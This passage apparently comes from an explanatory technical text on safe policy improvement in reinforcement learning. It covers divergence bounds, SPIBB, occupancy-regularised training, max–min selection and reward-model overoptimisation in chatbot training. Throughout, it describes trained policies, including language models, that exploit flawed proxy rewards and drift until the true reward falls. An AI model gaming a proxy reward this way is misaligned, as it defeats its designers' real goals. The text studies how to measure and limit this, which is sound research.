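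The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum\mu_\pi\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_b})$, grows more slowly. Switching entirely to an action that the baseline takes 1% of the time gives a chi-squared divergence of 99 but a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The matching limit requires the reward to be sub-Gaussian under the baseline, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution:

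$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[e^{\lambda(R-\bar R)}\big]\le\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

The constant $\sigma$ in this condition equals the standard deviation when rewards are normally distributed. When rewards lie between two known limits, $\sigma$ can always be set to half the distance between them.

The derivation uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, by which the average of any quantity $X$ under the learned policy is at most the KL divergence plus $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[e^X]$. With $X=\lambda(R-\bar R)$, the gain in average reward is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which gives

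$$\text{gain in average reward}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

One check is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a chatbot draws $N$ answers from the baseline and returns the one with the highest true score. An answer that beats a share $u$ of the baseline's answers becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as under the baseline. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers gives a KL divergence of $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or less if scores can tie. The table assumes normally distributed scores and gives gains in units of $\sigma$.

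| $N$ | KL divergence | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.69 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 5.59 | 2.34 |

At $N=16$, the KL divergence is at most 1.84 nats, which limits the gain to 1.92σ. The actual gain is 1.77σ, so no other policy at the same KL divergence could do much better. The chi-squared limit is slightly tighter than the KL limit at $N=2$, but it is more than twice the actual gain at $N=64$.

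These gains assume that the chatbot selects by the true score. If it selects by a proxy, and the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the true gain at $N=16$ falls to 0.88σ. Both limits also apply to losses, since the same derivation works for the negative of the reward.

Small departures from the baseline accumulate in longer tasks. If a policy departs from the baseline by $\kappa$ nats in each decision, the occupancy measures of the two policies can differ by up to $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ nats. One method that Brandfonbrener and colleagues test draws several actions from the imitated baseline at every step and takes the one with the highest estimated action value. With 16 actions drawn at every step and $\gamma=0.9$, the value can improve by at most 60.6σ. The limit would be 19.2σ if the choices didn't affect later states.

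### Guaranteed gains from small steps

An upper limit doesn't guarantee any gain. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced, provides a guarantee by moving only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to a new policy $\pi'$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_b+\alpha\,\pi'.$$

For a small step, weighting the advantages by the baseline's states instead of the new policy's is nearly right. Subtracting a bound on the error gives

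$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_b)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha\bar A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\alpha^2\gamma DS}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average advantage of $\pi'$ over the baseline in the baseline's states, and $D$ is the average $\ell_1$ distance between the two policies' action probabilities, which is at most 2. $S$ is the difference between the highest and lowest average advantage of $\pi'$ in any state. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general version. With exact values, that version reduces to the one above, except that its runs start from a given first action, which multiplies both terms by $\gamma$.

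For a step from careful towards fast, $\bar A$ and $S$ are both 0.55 and $D$ is 2, so the guaranteed gain is $5.5\alpha-49.5\alpha^2$. It is largest at $\alpha=0.056$, where it is 0.15 and the true gain is 0.30. For a complete switch to fast ($\alpha=1$), the formula gives −44, but the true gain is 3.79. The penalty grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, with the same $D$ and $\bar A$ still equal to $S$, the $\alpha$ that maximizes the guarantee falls from 0.056 to 0.005.

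Small steps are unnecessary when the exact advantages are known in every state, because the policy improvement theorem guarantees that switching fully to the best actions does no harm. Small steps help when the advantages are estimated from samples and only their average over the baseline's states is reliable. The new policy may then be worse than the baseline in states that the baseline rarely visits, and a full switch could lead the agent to those states.

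Trust-region methods allow any new policy within a certain distance, instead of only mixtures. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $\bar A$ now refers to the new policy itself, similar reasoning gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\;\ge\;\frac{\bar A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

For the careful robot, the penalty exceeds the first term for a step of any size towards fast, so this bound never guarantees a gain. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used method from 2015, therefore limits the KL divergence to a value that the user chooses. Its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a chosen ratio. Both usually take much larger steps than the bound justifies.

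### Approximate values and world models

The guarantees above also assume accurate values for every state and action, which a neural network can't provide. Eshwar and colleagues instead use an estimate that is never too high. Their method, reliable policy iteration, chooses the estimate farthest above the previous one, provided that applying the Bellman equation once would not lower it anywhere. For the careful robot, an estimate of 9.5 meets this condition because applying the equation raises it to $1+0.9\times9.5=9.55$. Further applications can only raise it towards the true value of 10, so 9.5 must be a lower bound.

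A conservative variant adds small steps with a guaranteed gain over the lower estimate, not over the true value. If the careful policy has a true value of 10 and a lower estimate of 9.5, a guaranteed gain of 0.3 means the new policy is worth at least 9.8, which could still be a loss. The lower estimate never decreases from one round to the next, so repeated losses can't take the policy's value below it.

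In an inventory-control task with 50 stock levels, the version with full steps had the best average result. Two older conservative methods estimated the values more accurately but found worse policies. In a task with sparse rewards, the original conservative policy iteration learned very slowly, so small steps can leave a large shortfall if training time is limited. Eshwar and colleagues warn that their methods can stall when no function of the chosen type gives a higher estimate that meets the condition.

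Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, study programs that learn a world model, a network that predicts rewards and next states. Such a model can be badly wrong about states the baseline rarely visits. In their example, it predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative, so a policy optimised in the model goes straight there.

One safeguard is to limit the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If this ratio stays below $1/\gamma$ and the model is sufficiently smooth, the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the model minus an error term. The error term uses the model's average error on the baseline's data, so one can estimate it before changing the policy.

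The ratio limit slows progress. Raising an action's probability from 1% to 50% takes at least 38 updates at $\gamma=0.9$ and 390 at $\gamma=0.99$. The error term can also be very large. For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.99, episodes last 1,000 steps on average, and no ratio exceeds 1.005, a model with perfect transitions and an average reward error of 0.001 has an error term of 302. By comparison, no policy's value can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1.

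DeepSPI, the practical algorithm, adds the model's prediction errors to PPO's objective in a way that limits their effect on the policy. Delgrange and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games in which actions were sometimes repeated at random, with eight training runs per game. Its aggregate scores were higher than those of PPO and of DeepMDP, which adds similar prediction losses without this limit. A DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO.

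The improvement guarantee doesn't cover these Atari runs. They used $\gamma=0.99$ and a clipping range of 0.1, which allows ratios up to 1.1, while the theorem requires ratios below about 1.01. PPO-style clipping also doesn't strictly keep ratios within its range. A variant called DreamSPI trains the policy only on trajectories predicted by the world model, which is closer to the theorem's setting. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the other methods. The Atari results therefore support DeepSPI as a training method, but they don't show that each update was safe.

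### A bound on the shortfall of a safe policy

An owner with an uncertain model may also want to know how far a safe policy can fall short of the optimum. Petrik and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 5 for the policy $\pi_S$ that has the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_S)\;\le\;\min\left\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e_{\pi^*}+\bar e_{\pi_b}\big),\;J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_b)\right\}.$$

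$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. Each state-action pair has a limit on the $\ell_1$ error of its estimated transition probabilities. $\bar e_{\pi^*}$ is the average of these limits, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each pair, and $\bar e_{\pi_b}$ is the same average for the baseline. The theorem assumes that the error limits hold, the reward is known and the baseline is deterministic.

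The second part of the minimum is the baseline's own shortfall, and it applies because $\pi_S$ is at least as good as the baseline. The first part takes four steps to prove:

1. Write the shortfall of $\pi_S$ as the optimal policy's improvement over the baseline minus the improvement of $\pi_S$.
2. Replace the improvement of $\pi_S$ with its worst-case improvement, which can't be larger.
3. Replace that with the optimal policy's worst-case improvement, which can't be larger either, because $\pi_S$ maximises this quantity.
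4. What remains is the difference between the optimal policy's true and worst-case improvement. It is at most the sum of how much the optimal policy's value and the baseline's value can each change within the set of possible environments. The two averages limit these changes.

This bound depends on model errors only where the optimal policy or the baseline goes. In the earlier uncertainty set for the robot, the error limits are 0 for careful, 0.04 for brisk, 0.14 for fast and 0.4 for reckless. With careful as the baseline and fast as the optimal policy, the first part of the bound is 52. If the owner trained on the estimated model as if it were exact, a simpler bound by Petrik and colleagues would apply, which depends on the largest error anywhere. That bound would be 216 because of the error for reckless, which neither policy uses. The simpler bound is not always weaker, although Petrik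 and colleagues describe it that way. If the error is the same everywhere, it is half as large as the first part of Theorem 5, which counts the error twice.

For this robot, both figures are much larger than careful's own shortfall of 3.79, so Theorem 5 guarantees only that the learned policy's shortfall is at most 3.79. The method would choose brisk, which has a shortfall of 1.08. The owner would need about 92,000 logged fast steps for the model errors to give a tighter guarantee. The owner also can't use the bound to choose between safe methods, because Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound for the stricter test that compares the learned policy's lowest value with the baseline's highest, even though that test can lead to an arbitrarily larger shortfall.

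### SPIBB on the breakdown robot

SPIBB can fall short of the optimal policy when data is missing, because it copies the baseline wherever an action has too few logged examples. Suppose the baseline drives carefully with probability 0.89, briskly with probability 0.10 and fast with probability 0.01. Its value is 10.37, so a learned policy can improve on it by at most 3.43. The owner logs 5,000 steps of the working robot, of which 4,450 are careful, 500 are brisk and 50 are fast, and sets the threshold at 100 examples.

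| Speed | Logged steps | Baseline probability | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4,450 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Brisk | 500 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Fast | 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Fast keeps its probability of 0.01, and the rest goes to brisk, the better of the two well-documented speeds. The new policy earns 1.505 per working step with a breakdown probability of 0.0203, so its value is $1.505/(1-0.9\times0.9797)=12.73$, which closes 69% of the gap to the optimal value of 13.79. The choice of brisk over careful is very reliable, because about 10 breakdowns are likely in 500 brisk steps, and careful would look better only if the log contained at least 28.

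A lower threshold would permit more fast driving. Nadjahi and colleagues used a threshold of 10 because it seemed to offer the best compromise. At that threshold, SPIBB would switch to fast if at most 3 of the 50 fast steps ended in a breakdown, assuming the estimate for brisk from the log is accurate. 76% of logs have that few breakdowns, so the lower threshold usually leads to the optimal policy.

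But if fast really had a breaking probability of 0.12, SPIBB would still switch to it in 13% of logs. The policy would then be worth 9.62, less than the baseline. A threshold of 100 prevents this loss but leaves a shortfall of 1.07 when fast is as good as it looks.

Logging another 5,000 steps would bring fast up to 100 examples, enough for SPIBB to choose it. However, sampling error in the breakdown rate over those 100 examples would still make brisk look better than fast in 23% of logs.

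### Finding the cause of the remaining shortfall

A shortfall of 1 could have several causes, and each requires a different remedy.

| Cause | Measurement | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Count the logged examples of the actions that look best, then collect more and retrain | There are few examples, and the true value rises with more |
| Distance limit | Loosen the limit and retrain | The true value rises |
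| Wrong reward | Score the policies under both the proxy and the true reward | The proxy value rises while the true value stalls or falls |
| Restricted policy class | Train the same type of policy to imitate a better one | The imitation also falls short |
| Incomplete optimisation | Find the largest one-step gain from a change that the method permits | A clear gain remains |

The SPIBB policy illustrates two of these measurements. In the working state, one more brisk step would gain nothing over the current policy, while one fast step would gain 0.155. Optimisation is therefore complete, and the remaining shortfall comes from the rule that keeps the probability of fast at 0.01. If training had stopped early, with probabilities of 0.49 for careful, 0.50 for brisk and 0.01 for fast, the policy would be worth 11.51 and one more brisk step would gain 0.14. Its shortfall of 2.28 would consist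 of 1.21 from incomplete optimisation and 1.07 from missing data.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) separates more of these causes in a single bound. Its method ignores the estimated value of any state-action pair that makes up less than a chosen share of the data. With a minimum share of 2%, the method would ignore the robot's estimated value for fast, and the best remaining policy would be brisk. The bound compares the learned policy with the best policy that rarely leaves the well-covered pairs. It has separate terms for sampling error, errors in estimating the coverage, the limits of the value function and of the policy class, and unfinished iterations. The sampling term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the log's size, but a larger log doesn't reduce the terms for a poor choice of value function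 or policy class.

Liu and colleagues also suggest checking the minimum share after training by computing how often the learned policy's action in the logged states is well covered. If it rarely is, the minimum is probably too high, and the owner should lower it and retrain.

Limiting how far a learned policy may move from the baseline can keep it short of optimal even with a perfect model. In the working state, the robot's baseline drives carefully 89% of the time, briskly 10% and fast 1%. If the learned policy may differ from this by at most 1 nat, the best it can do is drive carefully 34% of the time, briskly 45% and fast 21%, for a value of about 12.2. A limit of 2 nats raises the value to about 13.0, and reaching the optimal policy takes 4.6 nats. Loosening the limit may also let the policy exploit errors in the reward or the model, so the comparison has to use the true reward and fresh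 test runs.

A maze from Delgrange and colleagues shows how a restricted policy class can limit improvement. The program enters the upper of two corridors with probability 0.8 and the lower one with probability 0.2. Moving up earns a large reward at the end of the upper corridor but brings a much larger penalty at the end of the lower one. PPO's network learned the same internal representation for both end cells, so its policy had to act the same way in both. The best it could do was move right every time, for a value of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to distinguish the cells and reached about 8. Training PPO's policy for longer would not have closed this gap unless the representation changed.

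More optimisation can make a policy worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared a single improvement step with two methods that keep re-estimating the policy's values from the same data. The figures are normalised scores.

| Task and data | One step | Several full steps | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

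They attribute the losses on the medium data to having less relevant data as the policy moves away from the baseline, and to repeated optimisation favouring actions whose values are overestimated. Continued training helped on HalfCheetah with random data because that data covers more of the possible actions. A one-step gain in the estimated model is therefore only a reason to try further training, and separate data is needed to check whether the true value rises.

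The causes can also offset each other. Suppose the robot trains on the proxy that rewards commanded speed. With the original log and a threshold of 100, SPIBB still produces the policy worth 12.73, because the log contains no reckless driving and too few examples of fast driving. The missing data keeps the wrong reward from doing damage. If the owner adds many reckless steps to the log to fill this gap, SPIBB switches almost entirely to reckless driving, and the value falls to about 8.1. The owner should therefore check the reward before loosening a data or distance limit.

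## What experiments with all three policies found

In each of five tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the baseline with a policy trained on the proxy alone and with one trained on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the baseline. The penalty is a chosen strength times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the baseline. They call training with this penalty occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). In every task except the chatbot, they also trained a policy on the true reward.

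The table gives true rewards. Each figure is the median of five training runs, except for the fixed baselines. The last column treats the policy trained on the true reward as if it were optimal.

| Task | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of the gap closed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
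| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – | – |

In all five tasks, training on the proxy alone ended below the baseline and training with the penalty ended above it. Both differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. The shares are less certain. In traffic, the score of the policy trained on the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs, and shifting it by that much in either direction changes the share to 77% or 91%.

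In the pandemic task, the policy in the table closes little of the gap and scores 8.52 below the optimal policy. The best variant of the penalty, which uses KL divergence over states only, reaches −10.24 and closes 21% of the gap. Loosening the penalty doesn't help, since halving its strength lowers the score of the policy in the table from −11.17 to −27.16. By the checks described earlier, this suggests that the shortfall comes from the proxy, which omits the political cost of some decisions.

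A share of 124% is possible only because the policy trained on the true reward is not optimal. The optimal value must be at least about 9.17, the penalised policy's score, so the policy trained on the true reward closes at most 81% of the gap between the baseline and the optimum. One likely reason the penalised policy scored higher is that the tomato baseline, apart from its random actions, was already a policy trained on the true reward, so the penalty pulls a new policy towards mostly good behaviour. The shares in the other tasks may also be too high, because policies better than those trained on the true reward may exist there too.

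The chatbot has no such reference policy, so there is an improvement of 0.57 but no share.

### Which distance to penalise

Chatbot training usually penalises differences in action probabilities instead of differences in occupancy measures. The two are equal for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they can differ greatly in longer tasks. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step stays close to the baseline's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

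With a chi-squared divergence penalty on action probabilities, the policies scored −12.29 in the pandemic task and −74.8 in the insulin task. With a KL divergence penalty, they scored −12.20 and −73.4. All four scores are within about one standard deviation of the baselines, so penalizing action probabilities prevented the large losses but brought no detectable gain.

The choice between chi-squared and KL divergence matters less. With occupancy measures over states and actions, chi-squared scored −1.15 in the traffic task and KL scored −1.25. In the insulin task, they scored −47.6 and −48.9. In the pandemic task, the best KL score of −10.24 has a standard deviation of 0.54, so its lead over the best chi-squared score of −10.68 is within noise.

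Medians can also hide failed runs. One KL variant in traffic has a median of −1.34, well above the baseline, but a standard deviation of 22.6. At least one of its five runs must therefore have ended far below the baseline. If exactly one did, it scored about −58, and the average of the five runs is about −12.6.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The main caveat is that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, and a real project wouldn't have it. Their full results show how much worse other strengths performed. The table gives the share of the gap that the penalty on states and actions closed, with strength measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the baseline.

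| Strength | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −4,143% | 11% | −186% | −196% |
| 0.05 | −3,857% | 6% | −71% | 119% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 123% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 1% | 86% | 124% |
| 0.5 | 67% | −1% | 74% | 103% |
| 1 | 32% | 1% | −139% | 79% |

The best strength for the pandemic task would be disastrous in the other three. A strength of 0.2 works well in those three but leaves the pandemic policy only about as good as its baseline. An owner could try 0.2 on a new task, but it was tested on only four tasks, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the true rewards to identify it.

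In traffic, a penalty that is too weak does much more harm than one that is too strong. Even at 0.1, where the median looks acceptable, the standard deviation is 30 thousand, so at least one of the five runs collapsed.

The insulin task is an exception, since the policy trained with the strongest penalty also ended below the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that at this strength, a policy that does at least as well as the baseline on the penalised proxy also does at least as well on the true reward. The training therefore probably used an inaccurate estimate of the divergence or failed to optimise the penalised proxy.

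An owner who can measure the true reward in a few test runs could start with the strongest penalty and weaken it until a policy fails a test against the baseline. This is the fixed-order test described earlier for best-of-$N$ sampling. The owner could reach the best penalty strength in traffic before the collapse, but in the insulin task would stop at the first test and keep the baseline.

### Selecting by worst-case value

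Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, select policies without using the true reward. They assume the true reward has correlation $r$ with the proxy on the states and actions the baseline visits. Their max–min method looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over all rewards that fit this assumption. They trained policies at several values of $r$ and report selecting the one with the best worst-case value. The selected policies were trained with $r = 0.3$ for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the chatbot.

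They compared these policies with ORPO policies tuned on the true reward, again with five training runs per method.

| Task | True: baseline | True: ORPO | True: max–min | Proxy: baseline | Proxy: ORPO | Proxy: max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | 1,474 | 1,543 | 1,547 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −12.01 | −10.61 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −117.8 | −67.5 | −66.4 |
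| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | 6.37 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.21 |

Max–min training beat the baseline in all five tasks. ORPO earned a higher true reward than max–min training in three of them, but it fell below the baseline in the pandemic task, where Laidlaw and colleagues had found a gain. The two papers use different baselines, especially in traffic, so their scores are not directly comparable. Liu, Sun and Zheng report improvements over the baseline, but they report no policy trained on the true reward, so their results don't show what share of the possible improvement each method achieved.

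The standard deviations in their traffic results are also very small, at 0.2% of the max–min score, compared with about 4% for Laidlaw and colleagues' penalised policy. These deviations may understate how much the results would vary between training runs.

The next table shows worst-case values, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the baseline. The third column is for ORPO with a better-trained estimate of the divergence.

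| Task | ORPO | ORPO, better estimate | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

On this scale the baseline scores 0, because every reward in the set has the same average under it. All the trained policies score below 0, so their guarantees are worse than the baseline's, and an owner who went strictly by worst-case value would keep the baseline. The negative scores also show that max–min training didn't reach its optimum, which can't be below 0. Max–min is much less vulnerable than ORPO to a badly chosen proxy, but its gains in true reward were observed in experiments and aren't guaranteed.

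### How well the selection worked

The choice of $r$ strongly affected performance. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained max–min policies at nine values of $r$ in each of four tasks, and only 13 of the 36 settings beat the baseline on average: two in traffic, three each in the pandemic and insulin tasks, and five in tomatoes. All four selected policies were among the 13.

The worst-case values used to select a policy aren't directly comparable, because each is computed over the set of rewards for that policy's own $r$, and a higher $r$ rules out more of the harmful rewards. In the insulin task, the selected policy, at $r=0.9$, has a worst-case value of −1.7 and a true reward of −48.2 thousand. The policy at $r=0.8$ has a worst-case value of −11.3 but a true reward of −33.3 thousand, so selecting by worst case gave up about a third of the available improvement.

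That score of −33.3 thousand is also better than the −43.4 thousand that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training on the true reward. The two papers' scales may not match, because their baselines differ by about 10%. If they do match, the 86% share in the first table would fall to at most 64%.

The tomato results don't follow the stated selection rule. The chosen policy, at $r=0.4$, has only the seventh-best worst-case value of the nine.

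| $r$ in training | Worst-case value | True reward | Time in unvisited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | 0.13 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | −0.72 | 7.79 | 0.22% |
| 0.4 | −1.37 | 8.24 | 0.001% |
| 0.7 | −1.33 | 0.16 | 1.05% |

The worst-case values at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 are nearly equal, although two of these policies score far below the baseline's 5.96 and the third scores well above it. These values leave out states and actions that never occurred in the baseline's sampled runs. Including them could justify choosing 0.4, since that policy spends almost no time on them. The 0.4 policy would beat the 0.2 policy if the average reward for those states and actions were below about −300 standard deviations.

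In the same experiments, Liu, Sun and Zheng's ORPO policies scored between 0.11 and 0.84 in the tomato environment at regularization strengths between 0.021 and 0.05. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05. A gap this large suggests that implementation details matter as much as the nominal strength.

### Estimating the correlation

An owner can estimate $r$ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the baseline's behaviour, without running a new policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest computing the sample correlation, using Fisher's z-transformation to get a confidence interval, and then training with the lower end of that interval to be more cautious.

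For the parcel robot, the correlation between parcels dropped off and parcels that arrive intact is 0.53 under the baseline. If the owner opens the boxes from 100 baseline rounds and finds the same correlation, the 95% interval is about 0.38 to 0.66.

The estimated correlation $r$ would also set the strength of ORPO's penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that at a strength of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations of the proxy reward, a policy that does at least as well as the baseline on the penalised proxy also does at least as well on the true reward. This strength is 0.85 at $r=0.53$. The strength of 0.2 that worked best in three of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks would correspond to a correlation of 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, the formula would have given a stronger penalty than the one that scored best.

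### Restricting the possible rewards

Many rewards that fit a given correlation are implausible, so Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried a linear version of max–min training. It considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. In traffic, the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

With the proxy's features, the linear version had a positive worst-case value in both tasks where it was tested (0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic). This would guarantee an improvement if the true reward used only those features. But the true traffic reward uses commute time instead of speed, and the true pandemic reward adds political cost. With the true reward's features, the worst-case values fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so an improvement was no longer guaranteed.

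The linear policies still had higher true rewards than the ordinary max–min policies (−675 versus −750 in traffic, and −9.90 versus −11.01 in the pandemic). The worst-case weights can also help an owner improve the proxy. For the ordinary max–min policy in traffic, nearly all the weight falls on the distance between cars, so the owner should check first whether the proxy treats that distance correctly.

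### Training the discriminator

Both methods estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures with a discriminator, a network trained to classify whether a state and action came from the learned policy or the baseline. The estimated ratio is larger when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the learned policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code barely learned. In the traffic task, its loss stayed around 1.4, the same as if it always gave both policies equal odds. When they increased its training to 200 passes through the data per iteration, the loss fell below 0.2. A low loss on the training data could partly reflect memorisation, so it doesn't prove that the estimated ratios are accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that their discriminator's output matched the correct ratios well in the insulin task.

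The longer training roughly halved the time that the traffic policy spent in states and actions unseen under the baseline. It also improved ORPO's worst-case value in all four tasks where they tried it. The effect on true reward was mixed:

| Task | ORPO | ORPO, better estimate | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
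| Tomatoes | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the last two columns differ only within noise, so better discriminator training can account for nearly all of max–min's advantage in true reward over the original ORPO. In the traffic and tomato tasks, better discriminator training lowered ORPO's true reward, perhaps because a more accurate penalty also blocks useful departures from the baseline.

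### Reward-model overoptimisation

Chatbot training has used a distance penalty for years. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without one, the policy may drift from the supervised model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 by training against a smaller reward model and scoring the answers with a larger one. As the policy moved away from the starting model, the scores from the larger reward model first rose and then fell.

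Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar set-up with a starting model of 1.4 billion parameters. They varied the strength of the penalty instead of plotting distance. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further, and the scores show the same rise and fall. The scores come from the large reward model and are medians of five runs. The supervised model scores 16.37.

| Penalty strength | Chi-squared | KL |
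|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |

With the chi-squared penalty, setting the strength to about three times its best value lowers the true reward by 0.10, while setting it to about a third of that value lowers the reward by 2.89. An owner who can't measure the true reward should therefore prefer a penalty that is somewhat too strong over one that is too weak.

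The best chi-squared score is 0.13 above the best KL score, which is within noise because the KL runs have a standard deviation of 0.27. The more useful difference is that the owner doesn't have to choose the strength of the chi-squared penalty as precisely. Training with it beats the supervised model across a hundredfold range of strengths, compared with a threefold range for the KL penalty.

In the 2026 experiments, Liu, Sun and Zheng found a similar gain for the chi-squared penalty, 0.54 over a supervised model that scored 15.97. Max–min training gained 0.35 without using the large reward model to select $r$. An ensemble, which combines several reward models to make the proxy harder to exploit, reached the highest proxy score of the three methods but gained only 0.15 on the large reward model.

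These gains imply only a modest preference for the new answers. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a score difference of $d$ means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If the large reward model followed this rule and every answer improved by 0.57, people would prefer the new answer 64% of the time. The median win rate in GPT-4o mini's comparisons was lower, at 52.8%. Uneven gains across prompts, or errors by the reward model or GPT-4o mini, could explain part of the difference.

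All these chatbot experiments treat an answer as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between action probabilities and occupancy measures to matter once developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use, because early actions then affect later situations. Neither paper tested the methods on such tasks.
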